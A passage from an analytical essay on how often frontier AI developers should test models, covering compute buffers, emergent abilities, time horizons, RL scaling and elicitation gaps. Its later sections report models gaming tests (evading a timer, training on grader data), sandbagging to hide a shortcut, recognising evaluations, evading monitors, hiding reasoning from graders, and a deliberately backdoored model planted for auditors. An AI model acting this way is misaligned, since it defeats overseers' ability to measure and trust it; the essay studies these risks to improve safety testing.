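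| Fourfold | Day 40 | Day 100 (50 days late) | Day 40 (10 days early) |
| Sixfold | Day 60 | Day 60 (10 days late) | Day 60 (10 days late) |

Without a buffer, every schedule gives a late warning, because a test cannot detect an ability the model does not have yet. Sixfold testing does best in that column only because its single test happens to come soon after the crossing. If the model had crossed the threshold on day 15, sixfold testing would have missed it for 45 days, while the model's effective compute quadrupled. Twofold testing would have detected it on day 20.

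With a sixfold buffer, the last model would have set off the alert before the run began. The capability threshold is at five times that model's effective compute, so the alert threshold would be slightly below the model's own effective compute. Under its first policy, Anthropic would then have needed stronger security before training any further.

A sixfold buffer leaves the least time when the last model only just missed the alert. The new run then crosses the capability threshold on about day 60. Fourfold testing sets off the alert on day 40, which leaves 20 days to finish the tests and act on them. A round that took 30 days, about what Anthropic was hoping for in 2025, would end on day 70, ten days after the crossing, unless the company paused the run while it tested. With sixfold testing, the round would not begin until day 60. With twofold testing, it would begin on day 20 and end on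 day 50, ten days before the crossing.

A month of testing uses up more of the buffer early in a run than late. At constant speed, effective compute grows 2.5-fold between days 20 and 50, 1.75-fold between days 40 and 70, and about 1.4-fold between days 70 and 100. A developer therefore has to calculate d for each test from the speed of the run and the time the staff need.

### From effective compute to months

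The average growth rate across several models roughly indicates how long each interval lasts. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a k-fold increase takes 12 × log k ÷ log g months.

The table below uses the two annual rates from Anthropic's 2026 policy, ninefold for a normal year and 81-fold for a year at double speed. Both rates are illustrative, not measured or forecast.

| Increase in effective compute | At 9-fold annual growth | At 81-fold annual growth |
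|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Anthropic's original margin of 1.5 comes to 2.2 months at the lower rate and 1.1 months at the higher one. The company would have had that long to test the model, reach a decision and, to avoid a pause, finish any missing safeguards.

Calendar limits can also be converted into growth in effective compute. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute rises about 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six, so both of Anthropic's calendar limits, three months and later six, would have expired before a fourfold increase. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute rises ninefold in six months, which exceeds the old sixfold buffer, and the fourfold limit would come before the six-month one. Faster progress therefore brings a compute limit forward and allows more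 growth within a fixed number of months.

*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, identifies the Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months as the counterpart of the old fourfold trigger. It found that Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that the trigger was gone. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute could rise three- to ninefold between reports. Such a doubling in the pace of progress is also one of Anthropic's signs of automated research, so the schedule would allow the most growth just when an autonomy-relevant capability had appeared. The company's 30-day rule would shorten the wait only for a model already in use.

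Averages can mislead because effective compute grows unevenly through the year. In the 100-day run, the model's effective compute rises from its predecessor's level to four times that level in 30 days, whereas a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months at the average growth rate of ninefold a year. Between large runs, the developer's best model may hardly change. A six-month timer started at the beginning of the run would go off about 80 days after the run ended.

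### Whether to test at every doubling

In feedback on OpenAI's 2023 framework, SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, called the twofold interval a substantial improvement on Anthropic's fourfold one. It cited in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has read earlier in the same text, for instance by learning a task from a few examples. According to SaferAI, this ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute and substantially changed the risks that models posed. Another ability could therefore do the same over a threefold increase or less, and testing at fourfold intervals could miss it.

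*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which SaferAI cited, analyzed 34 language models over the course of training. The researchers measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so most of the change happened within a doubling of compute rather than a fivefold increase. The timing is less certain for the large models because the researchers had only 15 snapshots of each.

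A doubling makes SaferAI's point stronger, because even twofold testing could miss the whole change. But the example is a poor match for the danger the intervals are meant to catch, which is that an ability no earlier model had could appear just as suddenly, late in a run. In large models, the change came only 1–2% of the way through training. In the 100-day run, that would be day 1 or 2, when the new model is still far behind the last one tested. None of the schedules includes a test that early or needs one, because the earlier model already has the ability.

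Olsson and colleagues gave a more general reason to take that possibility seriously. Some abilities, such as adding numbers with several digits, are known to appear abruptly, and Olsson and colleagues warned that dangerous behavior might too. They also pointed out that many interesting abilities, including arithmetic, would barely show up in a model's overall loss. A developer that uses loss to estimate effective compute could therefore see the estimate grow steadily while a particular ability improved abruptly.

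If an ability goes from undetectable to dangerous over a w-fold increase in effective compute, a test for that ability cannot provide a buffer larger than w, however low the developer sets the alert. In the case SaferAI described, w is 5. Testing at every twofold increase in effective compute would then leave a margin of 2.5 for e and d, and testing at every fourfold increase would leave 1.25. Testing at every sixfold increase would be too infrequent even if the tests were perfect and instant. If w is 2, even testing at every doubling would leave no margin.

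This matters because the most obvious reply to SaferAI is that a developer can enlarge the buffer instead of shortening the interval. The two changes are equivalent in the inequality. Cutting Anthropic's interval from four to two would double its margin to 3, and so would raising its buffer from six to twelve. Anthropic mentioned both options for more dangerous models. But a buffer of twelve requires a warning sign that tests can detect that early. When the dangerous ability appears suddenly, the developer has to test for a simpler skill that comes before it, as Anthropic later did when it used software tasks of two to eight hours as an early sign of automated research. The developer then has to assume that the simpler skill will appear first, and far enough ahead.

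A larger buffer also halts training earlier if the company must stop at the alert. At ninefold annual growth, a twelvefold buffer puts the alert 13.6 months before the capability threshold, compared with 9.8 months for a sixfold one. With the larger buffer, a company that was slow to put its safeguards in place would lose more safe training.

The other reply is that testing takes time. In the 100-day run, twofold testing requires three rounds before the end instead of one, and if each round took a month, staff would have to start the second before they had finished the first. Hurried tests may also find less, and halving k achieves nothing if the rush doubles e. The review that led Anthropic to give up its three-month schedule found that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) or chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step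 by step), though the company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

A developer can avoid some of this cost by running quick tests at every doubling and starting a full round only if those tests show warning signs. The quick tests would have to be sensitive enough to catch early signs, or the shorter interval would falsely reassure the developer.

SaferAI staff again favoured frequent testing in a later review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on whether they tested by both time and compute and gave clear reasons for the frequency. Anthropic received 100%, and six companies received zero. The scores reflected whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and by then Anthropic's policy had no numerical buffer to judge its interval against. None of the twelve scored above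 50% on a separate criterion, which covered how companies allowed for improvements after training.

SaferAI also raised a concern that shorter intervals would not address. If a test triggers an alert, a developer might return to the last checkpoint, change the training data and repeat the process until the model stays below the alert level. The resulting model could be just below the threshold for several dangerous abilities at once. SaferAI thought such a model might be more dangerous than one that had crossed a single threshold, unless the buffers were very large. Repeated attempts could also favor models that perform worse on the tests than in use. In that case, e would grow with each attempt, while the developer would see only that the scores had improved.

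## Whether compute predicts when a dangerous capability appears

The rule for sizing a safety buffer, b ≥ k × e × d, is written entirely in units of effective compute, so it helps a developer only if each doubling of effective compute brings a roughly predictable gain in ability. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. More recently, they have tried to forecast what AI agents will be able to do and measured how far off the forecasts were.

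### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted published test scores for several families of language models against training compute. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near chance as compute grew and then rose sharply. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3's scores began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, and those of Google's LaMDA at about 10²³.

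One model family therefore needed about five times as much compute as another to gain the same skill. Effective compute is meant to correct for such differences, but the correction is only as accurate as the estimates of them. The graphs also had large gaps, because each point was a separate finished model. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Google's PaLM did no better than chance when trained with 3 × 10²³ operations and clearly better than chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴. With no model in between, the ability could have grown steadily over that eightfold increase or appeared all at once.

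*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right, it scores about 3% when it gets each digit right half the time. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. According to Quanta Magazine, when Schaeffer and colleagues scored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was correct, the sudden jump became a gradual rise.

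Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks they also measured cross-entropy loss, which reflects how much probability a model gives to the right answer, and found that it improved even in small models that scored near chance. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right, and they could not use the loss to predict when the ordinary score would rise.

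*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, and that researchers may not find a smooth measure until after they have seen the score jump. This is a serious problem for tests of autonomy. An agent that must get 20 steps right in a row succeeds 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 82% if each step is 99% reliable. A developer that tracked the reliability of single steps would see the danger coming if it had picked the right steps beforehand.

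Scoring can't explain every jump. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found a rise in in-context learning that happened mostly within a single doubling of training, even though they measured it by prediction error, which is a smooth measure. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, also found jumps under continuous measures and traced them to chance. They trained models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, and some learned a skill that others of the same size did not. The distribution of outcomes shifted gradually with scale, but a single series of models of increasing size could show either a smooth rise or a jump. A company that trains one frontier model at a given size sees only one of the possible outcomes.

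The point in a run at which a capability appears is also partly random. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open models with public checkpoints, using ten runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned the task, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and some smaller ones never did. The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so a jump after step 20,000 happened while training compute grew by 5% or less.

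Baherwani and colleagues then took the checkpoint from just before the leap and made it attend to the same earlier words as the checkpoint from just after. This one internal change produced most of the missing performance. The result is a clear example of an elicitation gap, because an ordinary test of the earlier checkpoint would have scored the skill as absent.

This work has established that coarse scoring exaggerates some jumps, and that some narrow skills do appear abruptly, at a point that compute alone doesn't determine. It is still unclear how a broad ability such as automating research develops. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reports that performance across the 202 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, tended to improve with scale, while performance on individual tasks improved gradually, jumped, stayed level or got worse. An ability that draws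 on hundreds of skills should behave more like the overall trend, unless the model lacks one essential skill and then suddenly acquires it.

### How large the forecasting errors are

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting a model's scores on six benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted that group's scores.

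Some methods predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. This measure was either a composite of benchmark results or the model's Elo rating, which is calculated from users' votes between pairs of answers. The table gives the typical error in predicting scores for the best models of their time, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

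| Predicting from | Directly | Through a benchmark composite | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.197 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.095 |

With an error of 12 points, a developer that expected its next model to pass 40% of a set of autonomy tasks could find that it passes 52%, above the 50% that Anthropic's first policy treated as an early sign of self-replication.

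The comparison somewhat disadvantages effective compute. Pimpale and colleagues counted only pretraining compute and did not adjust for better algorithms, whereas a release date reflects both larger runs and better methods. A company that knows its own efficiency gains might get an error below 0.119. Each group also contained few frontier models, so the errors are uncertain.

Pimpale and colleagues also checked how well each measure predicted a benchmark score when the measure's own value was already known. The error was 0.068 for the composite of other benchmarks, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Once a checkpoint exists, a few inexpensive tests therefore predict its other abilities better than its training compute does.

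Pimpale and colleagues left compute out of their forecasts of AI agents because developers no longer disclosed it for most frontier models. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept to a compute schedule.

### Time horizons as a measure of autonomous work

The best-known measure of autonomous work is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, which the agent usually finishes several times faster.

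From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). Growth then sped up, and forecasters underestimated it. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

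METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

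At that pace, the horizon grows 4.3-fold between tests if a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. This assumes that effective compute grows ninefold a year, the illustrative rate from Anthropic's policy, so a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. As an early sign of automated research, Anthropic used a range whose upper end was eight hours. A model with a horizon just under that at one test would be followed by one with a horizon of about 34 hours by the time the next test was due.

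The length of the time horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. Cotra reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would take about 13 months to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. One cause of the uncertainty was a shortage of long tasks. METR's suite had 31 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its November suite added far longer tasks.

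In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore reliable enough for planning how often to test, but the horizon estimates are too uncertain for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold set in hours.

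The same growth in time horizon can reflect different amounts of growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that improves at a constant rate will therefore move quickly from 3 minutes to 30, and its horizon will appear to jump. If difficulty also varies little among week-long tasks, which few people have been timed on, nobody would know until a model had passed through that range.

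Critics say the measure overstates what models can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own benchmark index.

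METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

I would expect this gap to cause false alarms more often than missed ones.

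### Why reinforcement learning weakens the clock

Total training compute combines pretraining and RL, although they build different abilities. RL helps most with tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Moving compute from one stage to the other therefore changes the model's abilities without changing the total.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on finding out how ability grows during RL. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems, tested them on problems they had held back, and found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

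R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, for example, the model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain while RL compute grows ninefold.

That ninefold growth in RL compute can barely change total training compute. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model whose RL run used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Suppose 3.75% is the midpoint of the curve and B is 2. RL compute then grows from 1.25% to 11.25% of pretraining compute while the model makes most of its gain, but total training compute rises by only about 10%, far short of a twofold trigger. Starting from 3.75%, a developer would have to increase RL compute about 29-fold to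 double the total, and 84-fold to quadruple it.

The definition of effective compute doesn't cover some gains from better RL methods, although in principle it should. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61 by making one part of the calculation more precise. No amount of extra compute would have brought the old method up to the new result.

RL's share of training compute has been rising. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. These figures are from 2025, and developers that keep their total compute secret rarely reveal how they divide it. The problem should shrink if RL's share becomes large. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total 5.5-fold, which would set off a fourfold trigger.

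So far, larger RL runs have not produced the leap that some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought they might bring the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. This is somewhat reassuring about the industry as a whole, but a chart of released models shows little about how quickly any one of them improved during its RL run.

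During the RL stage, RL compute may predict a model's progress better than total compute does. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted its performance at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports highly reliable predictions up to twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores. Predictions varied more for coding and planning, which are closer to the skills an autonomous agent needs. The curve also holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, so a developer that changes either must fit it again.

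### Gains that need no training

A finished model can become more capable without any change to its weights or training compute. Its users can let it reason for longer, give it tools, let it try several times or put it in a better scaffold.

Pimpale and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, when run in their simple scaffold. The same model solved 62.2% in the best public scaffold. In February 2025, they forecast that the best models of January 2026 would solve 54% in the simple scaffold. The better scaffold therefore raised the score by more than they expected from almost a year of new models. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it would increase sevenfold over that period.

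This conversion is rough because the best scaffolds were often tailored to the benchmark, but the result falls within the 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler cited for improvements after pretraining.

The gain varies widely between tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 55% with the simple scaffold and 66% with the best ones. This difference is much smaller, probably because fewer people had worked on scaffolds for Cybench. Repeated attempts also have limits. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help mainly with the mixed third, and only if there were a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

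A technique that doesn't help one model can also become valuable for the next. Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting did not beat ordinary prompting on mathematics problems until LaMDA's training compute reached about 10²³ operations. A developer that measured the elicitation gap on a smaller model would have found no benefit from the technique and chosen too small a buffer for the larger one. This effect is seldom visible in research on sudden abilities because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, many studies keep the scaffold fixed to isolate the effect of scale.

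### What else a schedule could count

Compute still has advantages as a trigger, because a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it begins and can check the total at any moment without testing the model. Spacing tests by compute is reasonable during pretraining, when methods change little from week to week. But a schedule based only on total compute can miss most of an RL run and every improvement in scaffolding.

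The simplest addition is a time limit, which covers improvements from any source, but the pace of progress changes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is right, a six-month limit now allows about as much progress as a twelve-month limit did before.

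Counting RL compute separately would reveal growth that the total hides. If a developer tested at every doubling of RL compute, a run that went from 1% to 16% of pretraining compute would include four rounds of tests, while the total grew by only 15%. The scaling studies also found their predictions reliable only about one doubling ahead. A developer could also test at the stages of development that the EU's code of practice already accepts as triggers, and when it introduces a scaffold or reasoning budget well beyond what the last round of tests allowed.

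Benchmark scores are the most direct trigger for a full round of testing, because they measure ability itself. A developer could start a round whenever a checkpoint's scores on quick tests exceeded the forecast by more than the usual error. This would catch a jump in ability whatever its cause, provided that the tests covered the right skill and scores weren't already near the maximum, though neither is guaranteed. RL tends to raise scores on the kind of checkable task that benchmarks contain, so a high score may overstate a model's ability to do open-ended research. A model's judgment could also improve without changing the score much.

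More triggers mean more testing, and a time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by only about 9% in two weeks, compared with more than fourfold in the 7.6 months that could pass between tests if they are triggered by each fourfold increase in compute.

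## Testing unfinished models: experiments and the developers' record

A model tested in the middle of a training run may score badly because it lacks an ability or because its training has not yet brought the ability out. A low score from a finished model is also ambiguous, because recent models often recognize tests and some can underperform on them without getting caught.

### From a checkpoint to a test result

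A checkpoint from pretraining does little except continue text. If testers ask it to fix a bug in a program, it may respond with more questions like theirs, as if it were writing a page of a programming forum. Testers therefore need to fine-tune it first. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the minimum that Anthropic's 2024 policy set for this, which was basic training in following instructions, using tools, and refusing as little as possible.

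A developer can deal with refusals by training a "helpful-only" version, which never learns to refuse, or by training the refusals out of a model that already refuses. Anthropic trained the refusals out of Claude 3 Opus in 2024, and suspected that this had damaged the model's abilities or made them harder to draw out.

The quality of the fine-tuning also matters. Anthropic informally estimated in 2024 that improvements made after training were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year. By that estimate, a checkpoint prepared with year-old methods would perform as though it had a third of the effective compute that current methods would give it. This threefold gap is twice the 1.5-fold margin that Anthropic's first policy left for elicitation and delays combined.

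Next, testers give the model tools and a scaffold, run the tasks, study the failures and rewrite the prompts. Then they check the transcripts. In its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes looking for broken tools, refusals and cheating. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that were new to these tests. When asked to speed up a language model's training, it moved the work into a function that the timer didn't cover. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic threw out the affected results, which would have made the model look more capable than it was.

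How long testing takes depends on the kind of test. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes question-and-answer tests as easy to design and quick to run. Automated tasks need realistic virtual environments, which take a lot of engineering, and sometimes need people to review what the model does online. Trials with human participants are slow. In one for Mythos Preview, 12 biologists each had 16 hours over three days to write a laboratory protocol with the model's help, and graders marked the results against a 96-point scheme. A less demanding test, on designing RNA sequences, allowed the model two hours, one graphics chip and a million tokens per attempt, and Anthropic ran eight attempts.

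Developers can't always wait for the final model before starting slow tests. Anthropic ran its human trials and expert red-teaming (in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help) on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. It chose the snapshot using automated tests and what its staff knew about the differences between versions. It compared scores on the automated tests to argue that the released model was about as capable in the ways that mattered. For those tests, it reported the highest score any snapshot achieved.

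This is a sensible way to divide the work, and a developer could also use it during a run, with one slow round of tests on an early checkpoint and then quick tests to see whether later ones have changed. It works only while the quick tests can tell two checkpoints apart. Anthropic's quick tests for automated AI research mostly couldn't do this. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the best human performance thresholds on the whole suite of research tasks, so the suite was no longer evidence that a model was below the danger level.

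### How much better elicitation can find

One of those tasks measures the elicitation gap unusually directly. The model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic judged a 200-fold speedup equivalent to eight hours of expert work, and a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours.

| Model | Scaffold | Best speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252× |
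| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399× |

Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor with the standard scaffold and did not reach the eight-hour mark. With the experimental scaffold, it passed the 40-hour mark and beat Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that was using the standard scaffold. These are best scores on a single task, so luck accounts for some of the difference. But a developer that set its alert at eight hours and tested only with the standard scaffold would have received no alert for Opus 4.6.

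Ordinary mistakes can have a similar effect. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that its software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of context when some could handle a million. Staff reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and concluded that the new scores didn't change any earlier decision. The company also wrote that late in the process it had found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

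Extra effort to draw out a model's abilities doesn't always raise its score. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, describes trying to improve Mythos Preview's results on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can do an ordinary job while secretly completing a harmful side task. The model succeeded without detection in about 3.8% of cases when it reasoned at length, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Searching for better prompts did not raise the rate significantly, and a variant that Anthropic had trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse.

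When prompted to act only if it was confident of success, the model attempted just one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered its success rate on a similar test, so Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model was good at choosing when to act or had been lucky.

Anthropic did no fine-tuning specific to these tasks, although such fine-tuning is the kind of elicitation most likely to expose a model that is holding back. Part of the reason is that training a model to get past a monitor that reads its reasoning would teach it to evade monitors, so the test would measure a skill the testers had just created. Anthropic thought it would be more informative to give a model a hidden goal through training and see whether it could keep the goal secret in normal use. Anthropic had written in 2024 that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard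 to draw out a dangerous ability and training the model to have it.

### Models that recognize tests or hold back

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. According to a news report by Upstox, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation, and complied more with safety expectations when it suspected either. Anthropic described the effect as moderate. According to notes on the Mythos Preview system card at jc-aiwiki, researchers who examined that model's internal activity found signs that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests.

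Anthropic tried to measure how much this mattered by suppressing the model's internal representations associated with suspecting a test, then running the tests again. The model misbehaved modestly more in some ways, especially by going along with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but deception and power-seeking changed little. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the researchers did not use the method in their most realistic tests, which gave the model real tools and copies of Anthropic's own code. They also had no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that misbehaved only when it believed the situation was real.

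For that reason, Anthropic relied mainly on monitoring how the model behaved when staff used it for real work. Test awareness does not affect this evidence, but it exists only once staff are already using the model, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to halt the run.

Developers have looked for alternatives to testing models on live systems. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic replayed a week of real staff requests to Mythos Preview before giving it access to live systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

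Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is a more direct threat to capability tests. It would widen the elicitation gap by an amount the model chose. Anthropic found one clear case in Mythos Preview, during a test of AI research ability. The model had used a shortcut to produce several submissions with unfairly high scores, and it deliberately handed in a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. It was trying to hide the shortcut rather than an ability, but the effect on the score was the same.

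Anthropic considered wider sandbagging unlikely but could not rule it out. Mythos Preview's scores on the secret side tasks fitted the trend from earlier models, and the company doubted that a model could aim for a plausible score without revealing the plan in its written reasoning. But Anthropic was surprised that the older Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview at keeping a password secret and at performing an action at a very low, controlled rate. When it looked through transcripts, it saw more ordinary explanations than sandbagging, such as the new model being easier to trick with text presented as its own words.

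The argument from written reasoning is weaker than it was in April, because developers can no longer assume that a model like OpenAI's Astra would reveal that it was sandbagging. OpenAI reported in September that Astra could sandbag on tests undetected by its monitors when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra also controlled its written reasoning better than Sol did and was less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI was testing what Astra could do under instruction, and did not report it sandbagging of its own accord.

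Training may make the problem worse. In about 8% of episodes in Mythos Preview's RL run, a technical error gave the software that calculates rewards access to the model's private reasoning. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave some things out of that reasoning. Anthropic did not know whether this had happened. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights one training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but left this out of its written reasoning.

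Anthropic has also tested its auditors. Four times, it gave them a model that colleagues had trained to misbehave. The most recent model inserted faults into code, but only after somebody had used it across several sessions with the same memory file. The auditors missed this. Anthropic pointed out that its staff did not at the time use models in a way that would trigger the behavior, though a new tool could change that.

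### Anthropic's record up to 2025

Anthropic's May 2024 account is the clearest statement that a developer was testing models at a set compute interval. The company said it was testing for autonomy, hacking and weapons-related abilities on the schedule in its first policy, including in the middle of a run. The account links to results for one finished model, Claude 3 Opus. It gives no date or result for any test during training and does not show whether the rule ever interrupted a run.

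The teams that evaluated Claude 3 Opus warned that they had probably under-elicited it substantially, and that more fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolding could make it considerably more capable. They still believed that it had not crossed any alert threshold. Anthropic later wrote that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, this contradicted both the earlier warning and the company's admission that some tests had lacked basic techniques.

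A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own assessments, replied in the comments that there had been significant under-elicitation. The commenter added that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across one. The post's author agreed about the last round of tests.

The reply is sound but incomplete. If a model is 20-fold short of a threshold in effective compute, a test that misses a fivefold gain does no harm. However, staff have to estimate that distance using the same tests, and the margin protects a company only while its models are weak. The missing techniques and the round that finished three days late had no visible consequences in 2024, but the same lapses would matter far more for a model one testing interval away from the threshold.

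Another commenter questioned whether the autonomy tests could measure the distance at all. Under the first policy, the danger level was a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic had sampled only five such tasks. A model that could do exactly half of all such tasks would pass two or fewer out of five about half the time. Anthropic may have made up for this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries.

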